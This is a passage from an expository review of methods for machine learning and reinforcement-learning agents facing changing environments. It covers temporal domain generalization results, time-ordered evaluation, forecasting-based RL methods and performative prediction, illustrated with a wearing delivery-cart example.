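Yu and colleagues also tested FreKoo++ on rotating crescents. Its error was 1.3%, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the last period. In this version of the test, the crescents complete a full turn every 20 units of time and the training data cover about 35, so every angle in the test had already occurred. FreKoo++ therefore had to learn when old conditions would return, which is easier than predicting new ones. Even a model trained on all the past data without regard to time had an error of only 13.5%.

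### Results on natural data

Nobody designed the changes in yearbook photographs or news headlines, so they are better evidence about whether real change is regular. In LoTiC's tests, the closest equivalent to Madaan and colleagues' latest model is one updated on each period in turn. The table compares their errors in future periods, in percent.

| Task | Underlying model | Updated in turn | LoTiC |
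|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | DINOv2, 86 million parameters | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Yearbook | DINOv2, 0.3 billion | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Headlines | DistilBERT, 66 million | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Headlines | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| Headlines | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Papers | DistilBERT, 66 million | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Papers | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 54.5 | 48.4 |
| Papers | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 41.8 | 42.6 |

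LoTiC did better in seven of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But with the largest language model, it gained half a point on headlines and lost 0.8 points on papers. A model of this size may already handle most of the change, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

Another task, writing the next sentence of a news article, was scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between the model's sentence and the real one. LoTiC raised the score from 10.7 to 13.0 with Qwen3 and from 11.5 to 14.3 with LLaMA-3. Madaan and colleagues warn that ROUGE-L often agrees poorly with human judgement and is a weak test of how well a model maintains its performance over time.

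The gains also depend on the assumed form of the change. On the yearbook photographs with the smaller network, the exponential form had an error of 9.3%. The error was 11.5% when a small network calculated $F_t$ directly from the date, and 12.9% with a recurrent form, which is worse than updating the model sequentially. An engineer would have to choose among these forms before seeing future data.

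FreKoo++ beat both the last-period model and the model updated period by period on every real-world dataset Yu and colleagues tested, though they used much smaller networks. The margin varied widely. On electricity demand, FreKoo++ cut the error from 25.8% to 10.1%. The training data covered 58 weeks and the test data the next two, so the model had already seen the same season once. On the popularity of online articles, which has no such obvious cycle, the error fell only from 34.0% to 31.1%.

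Two tests used house prices from 2013 to 2019. One divided the data into months, and the average error fell from 20.6 to 8.8. The other divided it into years, and the average error fell only from 9.7 to 9.3. The apparent benefit can therefore depend heavily on how experimenters divide time.

### Gains from averaging and gains from forecasting

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) took a more cautious approach in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*. Their method, TEA, trains a base model on all the past data, then makes a specialised copy, called an expert, for each period, working backwards from the most recent. A standard time-series method forecasts roughly where the next period's expert would lie. TEA then averages the parameters of the existing experts, giving more weight to those nearest the forecast.

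TEA uses a forecast but stays within the range of past models. Its average accuracy over seven collections was 75.8%, compared with 74.1% for the most recent expert and 72.7% for the base model. It beat the most recent expert on all seven, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. An equally weighted average of all the experts reached 74.6%, so part of the gain comes from averaging alone.

To test how much the order of the periods contributes, Liu and colleagues shuffled the training periods, which destroys any trend, and repeated the procedure on two collections.

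| Accuracy in future periods (%) | Yearbook | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.5 | 59.8 |
| TEA, periods shuffled | 95.5 | 60.9 |
| TEA, periods in order | 96.0 | 62.5 |

On the yearbook photographs, about 94% of TEA's improvement over the base model remained after the order was shuffled, so that share can't have come from a trend. On the satellite images, about 40% remained. The correct order added 0.5 points on one collection and 1.6 on the other, which suggests that both contain some regular change, though much less than TEA's total gain would imply.

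The method's lead was less consistent when Cai and colleagues later tested it with larger pretrained models. TEA outperformed a sequentially updated model in six of the ten natural settings, but did worse on the yearbook photographs with both networks.

### One collection, four studies

All four studies used the yearbook photographs, but they divided the years differently. The table gives error rates in percent. The LoTiC figures are for the smaller network.

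| Study | Training years | Test years | Latest model | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Each period in turn | Next 10 years | 7.4 | 18.2 (extrapolation) |
| Cai and colleagues, LoTiC | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, TEA | 1930–1993 | 1994–2013 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, FreKoo++ | 28 selected years | 12 later years | 11.0 | 5.4 |

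"Latest model" here means the model updated sequentially, except in Liu and colleagues' study, where it means the most recent expert. Its error ranges from 4.6% to 11.7%, a wider spread than any of the gains. The simple baseline in Liu and colleagues' study has a lower error than FreKoo++ has in its own study, but the test years and training procedures differ, so this doesn't show that the baseline is the better method. For the same reason, margins from different studies can't be compared. Comparing the methods would require running them all on the same years.

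The results agree better than they first appear to, because the methods differ. Madaan and colleagues found that extending the last change in a network's raw parameters doesn't work. LoTiC and FreKoo++ instead learn a compact description of the change from all past periods together, which gave at least a small improvement over the latest model on most natural datasets.

### Testing in the order of time

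A fair test has to use data in the order an operator would receive it. The engineer trains on early periods, chooses settings on later ones, and uses the last periods only once, for the final score. Researchers call this time-ordered evaluation.

Many studies instead choose settings on a random sample of the past data. Suppose the cart's operators did this by taking a few extra measurements on day 20 to choose between the straight line and the three-day average. On that day the line gives about 0.80 and the average about 0.81, so the measurements would barely help them choose. The two forecasts differ by 0.2 on day 40, but data from day 20 have a forecast lead of zero, so they don't test how well either method predicts later days.

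Testing on random samples also makes a method look more accurate than it will be at forecasting. If the operators hide the measurement from day 10, they can estimate $g$ for that day by averaging days 9 and 11. The wear cancels out, and the typical error is 0.035. They can't do this when forecasting day 40, because they don't yet have a measurement from day 41.

In a time-ordered rehearsal, the operators would fit both methods to days 1 to 10 and forecast day 20. The line's typical error would be 0.08 and the average's 0.11, so the line would tend to do better. But this is a single trial with a noisy outcome, and it tests only whether the trend lasted until day 20. If the wear stops that night, the line becomes the wrong method, and no rehearsal on the earlier data could have shown this.

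Madaan and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind. At each period, they find the step size that would have best predicted the present from the previous period, and use it for the future. They point out that Time Vectors, an earlier method reported to extrapolate language models successfully, relied on unlabelled future data and on settings chosen using labelled future data. They attribute the difference between those results and their own to this access to future data.

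LoTiC's settings came from validation data in the observed years, so the future didn't influence them. But validating on those data didn't require predicting ahead, so it couldn't show which settings would extrapolate well. Liu and colleagues also validated on past data, using a random tenth of each period. TEA's setting for how strongly the average favours the nearest experts ranges from 0.5 to 5 across the collections, and FreKoo++ also varies its training weights by collection. If the test periods guided any of these choices, the reported gains are too high.

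Pretrained language models raise a further problem because their original training data may include text from the "future" years used for testing. This is probably true of LLaMA-3 and Qwen3, which appeared in 2024 and 2025, while the test data for LoTiC end in 2022. It is probably also true of T5, which appeared in 2019 and which Madaan and colleagues test on news from before 2017. All the methods in a comparison share this advantage, so it doesn't obviously favour extrapolation. But the tests don't match real forecasting, where no data from after the cutoff date are available.

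### An experiment that would settle the question

The natural collections contain hundreds of thousands of examples but very few histories. The yearbook photographs record one sequence of changing fashions, and the satellite images record one of changing land use. More images from the same years would make the estimate of each path more precise, but they wouldn't show how often such paths continue, which is the frequency to compare with the break-even probability of 0.51.

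A better experiment would follow a few hundred machines, such as delivery carts or robot arms, through a year or more of ordinary work. The experimenters would record each machine's state, command and next state so they could fit world models to the data. They should allow normal repairs and changes of load, because these events end trends.

At many different dates, they would freeze a set of models for each machine:

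- the latest model, fitted to a recent window
- a model that extends the trend
- a compromise between these two
- a model that takes the date as an input
- a model with a compact changing part, like LoTiC's.

All the models would get the same past data. The experimenters would choose every setting by fitting the models to earlier parts of that data and checking their predictions on later parts, and they would fix the methods before the test period began. Each model would then predict the machine's behaviour one day, one week and three weeks ahead.

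The scores need a reference point, and a model refitted just before each test day would provide one. Let $E$ be the expected squared error. The share of the avoidable error that extrapolation removes is

$$\frac{E_{\text{latest}} - E_{\text{extrapolated}}}{E_{\text{latest}} - E_{\text{refitted}}}.$$

For day 40 on the worn cart, the latest model is the three-day average from day 20, and the refitted model uses data from days 37 to 39. The share is about 95% in this case, but it would be negative for any machine where extrapolation made predictions worse.

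The number of machines matters more than the number of measurements from each. If extrapolation beats the latest model on 60% of machines, the experimenters need about 200 independent machines for an 80% chance of distinguishing that result from an even split. Machines that share a building or a repair schedule would each provide less evidence, since one event could end all their trends together.

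Whether real change is regular enough to extrapolate may well depend on the kind of machine and how far ahead the forecast looks. If extrapolation gives the better forecast for most motors one week ahead but for only half of them three weeks ahead, operators would know to extend a trend for about a week and then measure again.

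## Does anticipating change lead to better decisions?

If the cart keeps wearing, a straight line through all twenty measurements predicts $g$ on day 40 about four times as accurately as the average of the last three days, but that doesn't guarantee a better trip. Suppose shelves stand behind the target again, so the penalty is 5 for each metre past it and 1 for each metre short. The operators divide 10 metres by their forecast of $g$ and send the result as a single command, which they can't correct afterwards.

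| Value used for day 40 | Typical error | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average of days 18–20 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| Straight line through days 1–20 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| The same line plus 0.056 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Average of days 37–39 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

The outdated average leaves the cart about 2.6 metres short, a large error that is penalised lightly. The line's errors are much smaller, but about half of them send the cart into the shelves, so the average penalty is the same. Adding 0.056 to the line's forecast makes it less accurate but nearly halves the penalty, because most of the errors now leave the cart short. Operators who can wait until day 39 do better with a simple average than with any forecast from day 20.

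A better forecast can make no difference if it leads to the same plan as a worse one, or if replanning would correct the worse forecast's error. An experiment on anticipation therefore has to measure the agent's reward as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

### Forecasting how well a policy will do

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) presents Prognosticator, an algorithm that forecasts how much reward a policy will earn. It has no world model and doesn't predict states.

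1. The algorithm takes a candidate policy and estimates how much reward it would have earned in each past episode, when a different policy was acting. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to records of actions that the candidate takes often. If the old policy ran with probability 0.5 and the candidate runs with probability 0.8, the reward after a recorded run counts 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times.
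2. It fits a curve to these estimates over time.
3. It extends the curve over the episodes until the next update and takes the average.
4. It adjusts the policy to raise this forecast, and starts again with the adjusted policy.

The forecast gives some past episodes negative weight, so a policy can improve its forecast by having done worse in them. This sounds like a mistake, but it follows from fitting a trend. Let $J_1$ to $J_4$ be a policy's estimated rewards in four episodes. The least-squares line through them predicts

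$$\hat J_5 = -0.5\,J_1 + 0\,J_2 + 0.5\,J_3 + 1.0\,J_4 .$$

Suppose policy A would have earned 8, 7, 6 and 5 in four past episodes, and policy B 1, 2, 3 and 4. Continuing each trend gives a forecast of 4 for A and 5 for B, although A did better in every past episode. B's low first score raises its forecast because it makes the upward trend steeper. A method that only averages past scores, over all episodes or just the recent ones, ranks A higher.

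Negative weights also amplify noise. If the estimates have independent noise with equal variance, this forecast has 1.5 times the variance of a single estimate, while a plain average of the four has 0.25 times. An optimizer may then choose a policy because its early scores were low by chance.

Chandak and colleagues therefore tested two versions that use sine and cosine curves instead of a line, so the weights change sign several times. The second version also gives more influence to episodes that the candidate policy would have been likely to produce, which reduces the noise but can introduce bias. They prove that the first version's forecast is right on average in an environment that doesn't change, provided the estimates for different episodes are independent.

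"Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs" tests Prognosticator on three simulated tasks: dosing insulin for a diabetic patient whose body parameters oscillate, recommending items to a user whose interests change with the seasons, and reaching a moving goal. It compares Prognosticator with one method that updates the policy using only the latest experience and another that uses all the data so far. None of the three methods was given the rule behind the change.

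When nothing changed, all the methods recommended items about equally well. As the changes became faster, the two comparison methods soon fell behind on this task and on the moving-goal task. On the insulin task, the second version of Prognosticator did best, while the first was no better than training on all the data because its importance-sampling estimates were too noisy.

These results favour forecasting, but Chandak and colleagues compared it only with a method that keeps just the latest experience and one that keeps everything, not with the moderate-length window that proponents of the first view recommend. They also tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each task and reported the best, which an operator facing an unknown future couldn't do. Two of the tasks were cyclic by design, which suits sine curves. They also assume that changes are smooth and come from outside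 causes.

### Forecasting the environment itself

In most simulations, the environment does not change while the agent trains. A real environment keeps changing, so an agent that trains for longer learns a better policy for conditions that are further out of date. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. If each policy update takes a second, the robot can observe the box ten times and update once after each observation, or observe it four times and update three times after each. Observing more often improves its predictions of the box's position but leaves less training between observations.

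Their method, ProST (Proactively Synchronizing Tempo), builds a world model of the next episode.

1. After each episode, the agent observes a noisy value of a parameter that describes the current conditions.
2. ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series, predicts the parameter's next value.
3. A set of neural networks predicts the next state and reward from the state, the action and the predicted parameter.
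4. The agent trains its policy in simulations from this model until the next episode begins.

To choose the training time, Lee and colleagues derive a two-part upper bound on dynamic regret. The part due to errors in the forecast model grows with training time, while the part due to insufficient training shrinks. ProST chooses the training time that minimizes their sum. In a test of five training times between 38 and 190 steps, all at one speed of change, 152 steps came close to the best result.

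Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on three simulated robots. They multiplied the reward for moving forward by a parameter that followed either a sine wave, at one of five speeds, or one of two real data series, and kept the dynamics fixed. The table gives the average returns for the hopper. MBPO, a similar method, learns a world model but doesn't forecast.

| Parameter | Total change | Prognosticator | Latest experience only | All past data | MBPO | ProST |
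|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, slowest | 16.1 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Sine, medium | 47.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 100.4 |
| Sine, fastest | 77.9 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 102.5 |
| Real data A | 8.3 | 104.7 | 119.0 | 115.2 | 100.3 | 111.4 |
| Real data B | 4.7 | 80.8 | 131.2 | 110.1 | 100.3 | 127.7 |

The comparison between ProST and MBPO comes closest to isolating the effect of forecasting. Across the three robots, ProST scored higher in 13 of the 15 sine-wave settings. But ProST also received the parameter's past values, which MBPO apparently did not, so part of the gain may come from knowing the current conditions.

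On the hopper, ProST did best when the parameter changed quickly. With the slowest wave, all four other methods scored higher. On both real series, the agent that made no forecast and learned only from its latest experience scored highest. The real series changed least in total, so there was less to anticipate, and they may also have been harder to predict than a sine wave. Several published results are identical across settings or have an unexpected sign, so small differences are weak evidence.

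### Forecasting errors in the observations

Suppose a car's navigation system places the car two streets too far north all day, and is off by a different distance the next day. The car and the roads haven't changed, but the driver will turn in the wrong places. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with this problem. Each episode adds a fixed, unknown offset to the agent's observations, and the offsets vary between episodes according to real time series.

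Their method, FORL, uses a forecast and then checks it against what happens in the episode.

1. Before deployment, engineers train a policy and a diffusion model, a network that can generate many different answers, on data without offsets. The diffusion model reads recent actions and the changes in position that followed, and proposes places where the agent could be. An agent that moves north three steps and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of some wall. The offset cancels out of these changes, so it doesn't disturb the model.
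2. Lag-Llama, a pretrained time-series model, predicts the offsets of the coming episodes from those of past episodes.
3. At the start of an episode, the agent subtracts the average predicted offset from its observations.
4. After a few steps, it compares the forecast's samples with the places proposed by the diffusion model. For each coordinate, it uses the forecast sample that lies closest to one of those places.

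The forecaster needs the true offsets of past episodes. The experimenters revealed these only after a whole batch of episodes, so the agent had to forecast several episodes ahead. The table gives average scores over five data series, where higher is better.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Point robot, large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
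| Ant, small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 75.1 |
| Ant, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 34.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 21.3 |

The forecast alone raised the average score on every task, but a bad forecast could lower scores. Ada and colleagues tested 40 combinations of task and data series, including two further tasks, and in six of these combinations the forecast alone gave a lower average score than no correction. With one series in the large maze, the score fell from 16.2 to 2.4. FORL scored 42.9 in the same setting because the agent could check the forecast against its own movements.

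The diffusion model alone, with no record of past offsets, did about as well as the forecasts did with that record. Inferring the present condition, which is the approach in the third view, therefore helped about as much here as predicting it. The full method scored 98% higher than the diffusion model alone.

Ada and colleagues also tried a policy trained to tolerate errors in its observations. In the large maze, it averaged 2.8 by itself, 21.6 with the forecast and 71.9 with FORL. Tolerance to small errors didn't help while the offset was large, but it helped a great deal once FORL had removed most of the offset.

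The experiments apply only indirectly to a world model with outdated dynamics, because the dynamics never changed and FORL handles only errors that add a fixed amount to each coordinate. The tests also kept the policy fixed, so they didn't compare forecasting with frequent retraining.

### Planning for rewards that move

In *Optimal Control of the Future*, Bai and colleagues extend prospective learning to agents that act, with a method called Prospective Learning with Control (PLuC). They tested it on a track of seven cells, where reward alternates between two places three cells apart. Each reward appears on a fixed ten-step schedule and then decays. The agent moves one cell at a time and never restarts, so a good plan is to leave the first place before its reward runs out and reach the second just as a new reward appears. Leaving early means giving up a small reward and earning nothing on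 the way.

PLuC learns to do this as follows.

1. The agent moves at random for 200 steps and records its position, the time and the reward.
2. It fits two models that take the position and the time as inputs. One predicts the reward at that moment, and the other predicts the total discounted reward afterwards.
3. It lists every legal sequence of moves up to a planning horizon. With three options at each of six steps, there are $3^6 = 729$.
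4. It scores each sequence and makes the first move of the best one. Then it refits both models and plans again.

For a sequence of positions $x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+H}$, the score is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1}\,\hat r(x_{t+h},\,t+h) \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\hat v(x_{t+H},\,t+H),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat v$ the predicted later total and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The clock advances with each simulated step, so the planner can see that a place which is empty now will have a reward in three steps. Removing either model made the agent learn more slowly.

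Bai and colleagues compared PLuC with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, FQI, SAC and PPO, each with and without the current time as an input. The versions without it never reached the best possible reward, however long they ran. At a cell between the two places, an agent that knows only its position must always turn the same way or choose at random, so it can't travel back and forth on schedule. With the time as an input, all three algorithms eventually reached the best possible reward. PLuC reached it about 20 steps after its random phase, and Bai and colleagues describe the others as orders of magnitude slower.

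The time input therefore explains why the agents could reach the optimum. Something else must explain why some time-aware agents learned faster than others, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the prospective method. PLuC's planner was given the rule that determines where each move leads, while the other algorithms had to learn the value of moves from experience. PPO updated its policy only every 512 steps, so PLuC had finished learning before PPO's first update. In the paper's description of time-aware FQI, the value of the next position is calculated using the current time instead of the next time step. If the program does the same, FQI would be at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues didn't report results for PLuC without time, which would have shown how well its planner works on its own.

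An earlier experiment on a similar track partly separates the two effects. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai and colleagues replaced an ordinary agent's training objective with a prospective one, which improved its results even when it wasn't given the time. This agent still left each place a few steps too early. Giving it the time as well brought it close to the optimum. All the agents could see their last 20 actions, which may have given them some idea of the time.

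Both tasks are very easy to forecast because moves always work as intended, the rewards repeat exactly, and the time embedding contains waves that fit the schedule. The rewards appear whatever the agent does, so these experiments don't test change that the agent causes. Under certain conditions, PLuC's approach provably reaches the optimum with enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

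### When the decision causes the change

Suppose a delivery fleet can use two roads. Travel time on each rises linearly with the share of the fleet using it, from 10 minutes when the road is empty to 20 when the whole fleet is on it. Every morning, the dispatcher sends everyone to the road that was faster the day before. If the whole fleet used the first road yesterday, the second was faster, so everyone goes there today. Tomorrow they all switch back, so the trip takes 20 minutes every day.

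Extrapolating the pattern doesn't help. After a few days, the dispatcher may notice that the travel time on the first road alternates daily between 20 and 10 minutes. She predicts 10 minutes for tomorrow, which would be right if she didn't act on it, but she sends everyone there and the traffic makes the trip take 20.

She has to predict how travel times respond to her own decision. If a share $s$ takes the first road, the average trip takes

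$$s\,(10 + 10s) + (1-s)\,\big(10 + 10(1-s)\big) = 10 + 10\,\big(s^2 + (1-s)^2\big)$$

minutes. An even split gives 15 minutes, the lowest possible value.

A world model can represent this because it predicts the consequences of actions. But the dispatcher's records cover only empty and full roads, so she would have to try some intermediate splits to learn whether half the fleet causes half the delay. The cart's operators would have a similar problem if use caused the wear. Suppose each trip lowers $g$ by 0.001 and the cart has made ten trips a day. Extrapolating the past trend gives $g = 0.60$ on day 40, but if the operators make twenty trips a day from now on, $g$ will fall to 0.40 by then.

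Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data $Z$ after someone puts a model with parameters $\theta$ into use, and let $\ell$ be the loss. Two kinds of solution are possible:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

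A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would not improve it. The best model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

Repeated retraining means fitting a model to the latest data, putting it into use, collecting new data and fitting it again. Whether the predictions settle depends on how strongly people react to them. Suppose an app publishes a forecast of $\theta$ minutes for one road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so the trip takes $20 - 0.5\,\theta$ minutes. Starting from a forecast of 10, retraining gives 15, 12.5 and 13.75, and the forecast eventually settles at about 13.3. If drivers react more strongly and the trip takes $30 - 1.5\,\theta$ minutes, retraining from 10 gives 15, 7.5 and 18.75, and the swings keep growing.

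A similar condition applies in general. Retraining settles if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ limits how strongly such a shift changes the slope of the loss, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. For squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so a reaction of 0.5 meets the condition but one of 1.5 doesn't. The dispatcher's rule doesn't meet it either, because a difference of one second is enough to move the whole fleet.

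Older data can help here, even though they describe the effects of earlier models. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges on a wider class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the example with the stronger reaction, averaging the last two rounds is enough. After forecasts of 10 and 15, the next three are 11.3, 10.3 and 13.8, and the forecasts eventually settle at 12.

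But the fleet can settle into an arrangement that is slower than necessary. Suppose the second road is now a motorway that always takes 20 minutes, and the dispatcher moves a few vehicles each day to whichever road was faster. The first road is faster until the whole fleet is on it, so every vehicle ends up there and takes 20 minutes. This arrangement is stable because no vehicle could save time by switching. An even split would average 17.5 minutes, with half the fleet taking 15 minutes and the other half 20.

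Retraining can even settle on the worst choice, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows. The same mathematics describes a café that opens $\theta$ extra hours, at a cost of $\theta^2/2$. It earns $z$ per extra hour, and $z = 0.6\,\theta$ because more customers come once they know the café stays open late. With 5 extra hours, it earns 15, spends 12.5 and makes a profit of 2.5.

The manager then assumes that $z$ will stay at last month's value of 3. He opens for 3 hours, the best choice for $z = 3$, but fewer customers now come, and the profit falls to 0.9. The next month he opens for 1.8 hours, and eventually he doesn't open at all, which gives a profit of zero. Every other choice would have earned more. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which a stable model's loss is close to the lowest possible, but this example does not meet them.

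### A comparison that includes failed forecasts

None of these experiments compared forecasting, frequent updating and cautious planning using the same data and computing time. Chandak and colleagues didn't include a moderate window, Lee and colleagues didn't include a cautious planner, and neither Ada and colleagues nor the PLuC experiments included both. The sine waves and the seven-cell track also kept the same pattern throughout each test.

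The cart example shows why it matters when a pattern breaks. Suppose the operators have enough measurements that they can ignore noise, and the shelves are still behind the target. On day 20, they have to choose the command for day 40.

| Plan | Command (units) | Penalty if the wear continues | Penalty if it stops on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the recent value, 0.81 | 12.35 | 2.59 | 0.12 |
| Forecast 0.60 | 16.67 | 0 | 16.67 |
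| Allow for 0.60 to 0.80 | 13.04 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

Judged by squared prediction error, the forecast was the better choice once the wear was slightly more likely than not to continue. With these penalties, it has the lowest expected penalty only if the probability of continued wear is above about 0.87. The recent value is best below about 0.83, and the cautious plan is best between those two thresholds. If the penalty for overshooting were no larger than the penalty for stopping short, the forecast would again beat the recent value at only slightly better than even odds.

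A fair experiment would give every agent the same planner, the same type of world model and the same past data. One agent would refit its model as often as it could, another would extrapolate past changes to predict the future dynamics, and a third would plan for a range of possible dynamics. Others would combine these methods, for instance by planning for a range around a forecast and narrowing it as new data arrive. An agent given the true future dynamics would show how much reward was available.

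Computing time has to include everything an agent does. A cautious planner as slow as RATS uses time that another agent could spend refitting its model or searching further ahead. Measurements should count as well, since an agent loses reward when it stops work to test itself.

The experimenters would vary how long the agents have to act before the next update, whether the agents can correct a mistake during a task, and how often trends break without warning, from never to most of the time. They would also include some changes that the agents cause themselves. They should report the worst episodes along with the average reward, because a forecast that usually helps may occasionally make a robot crash into the shelves.
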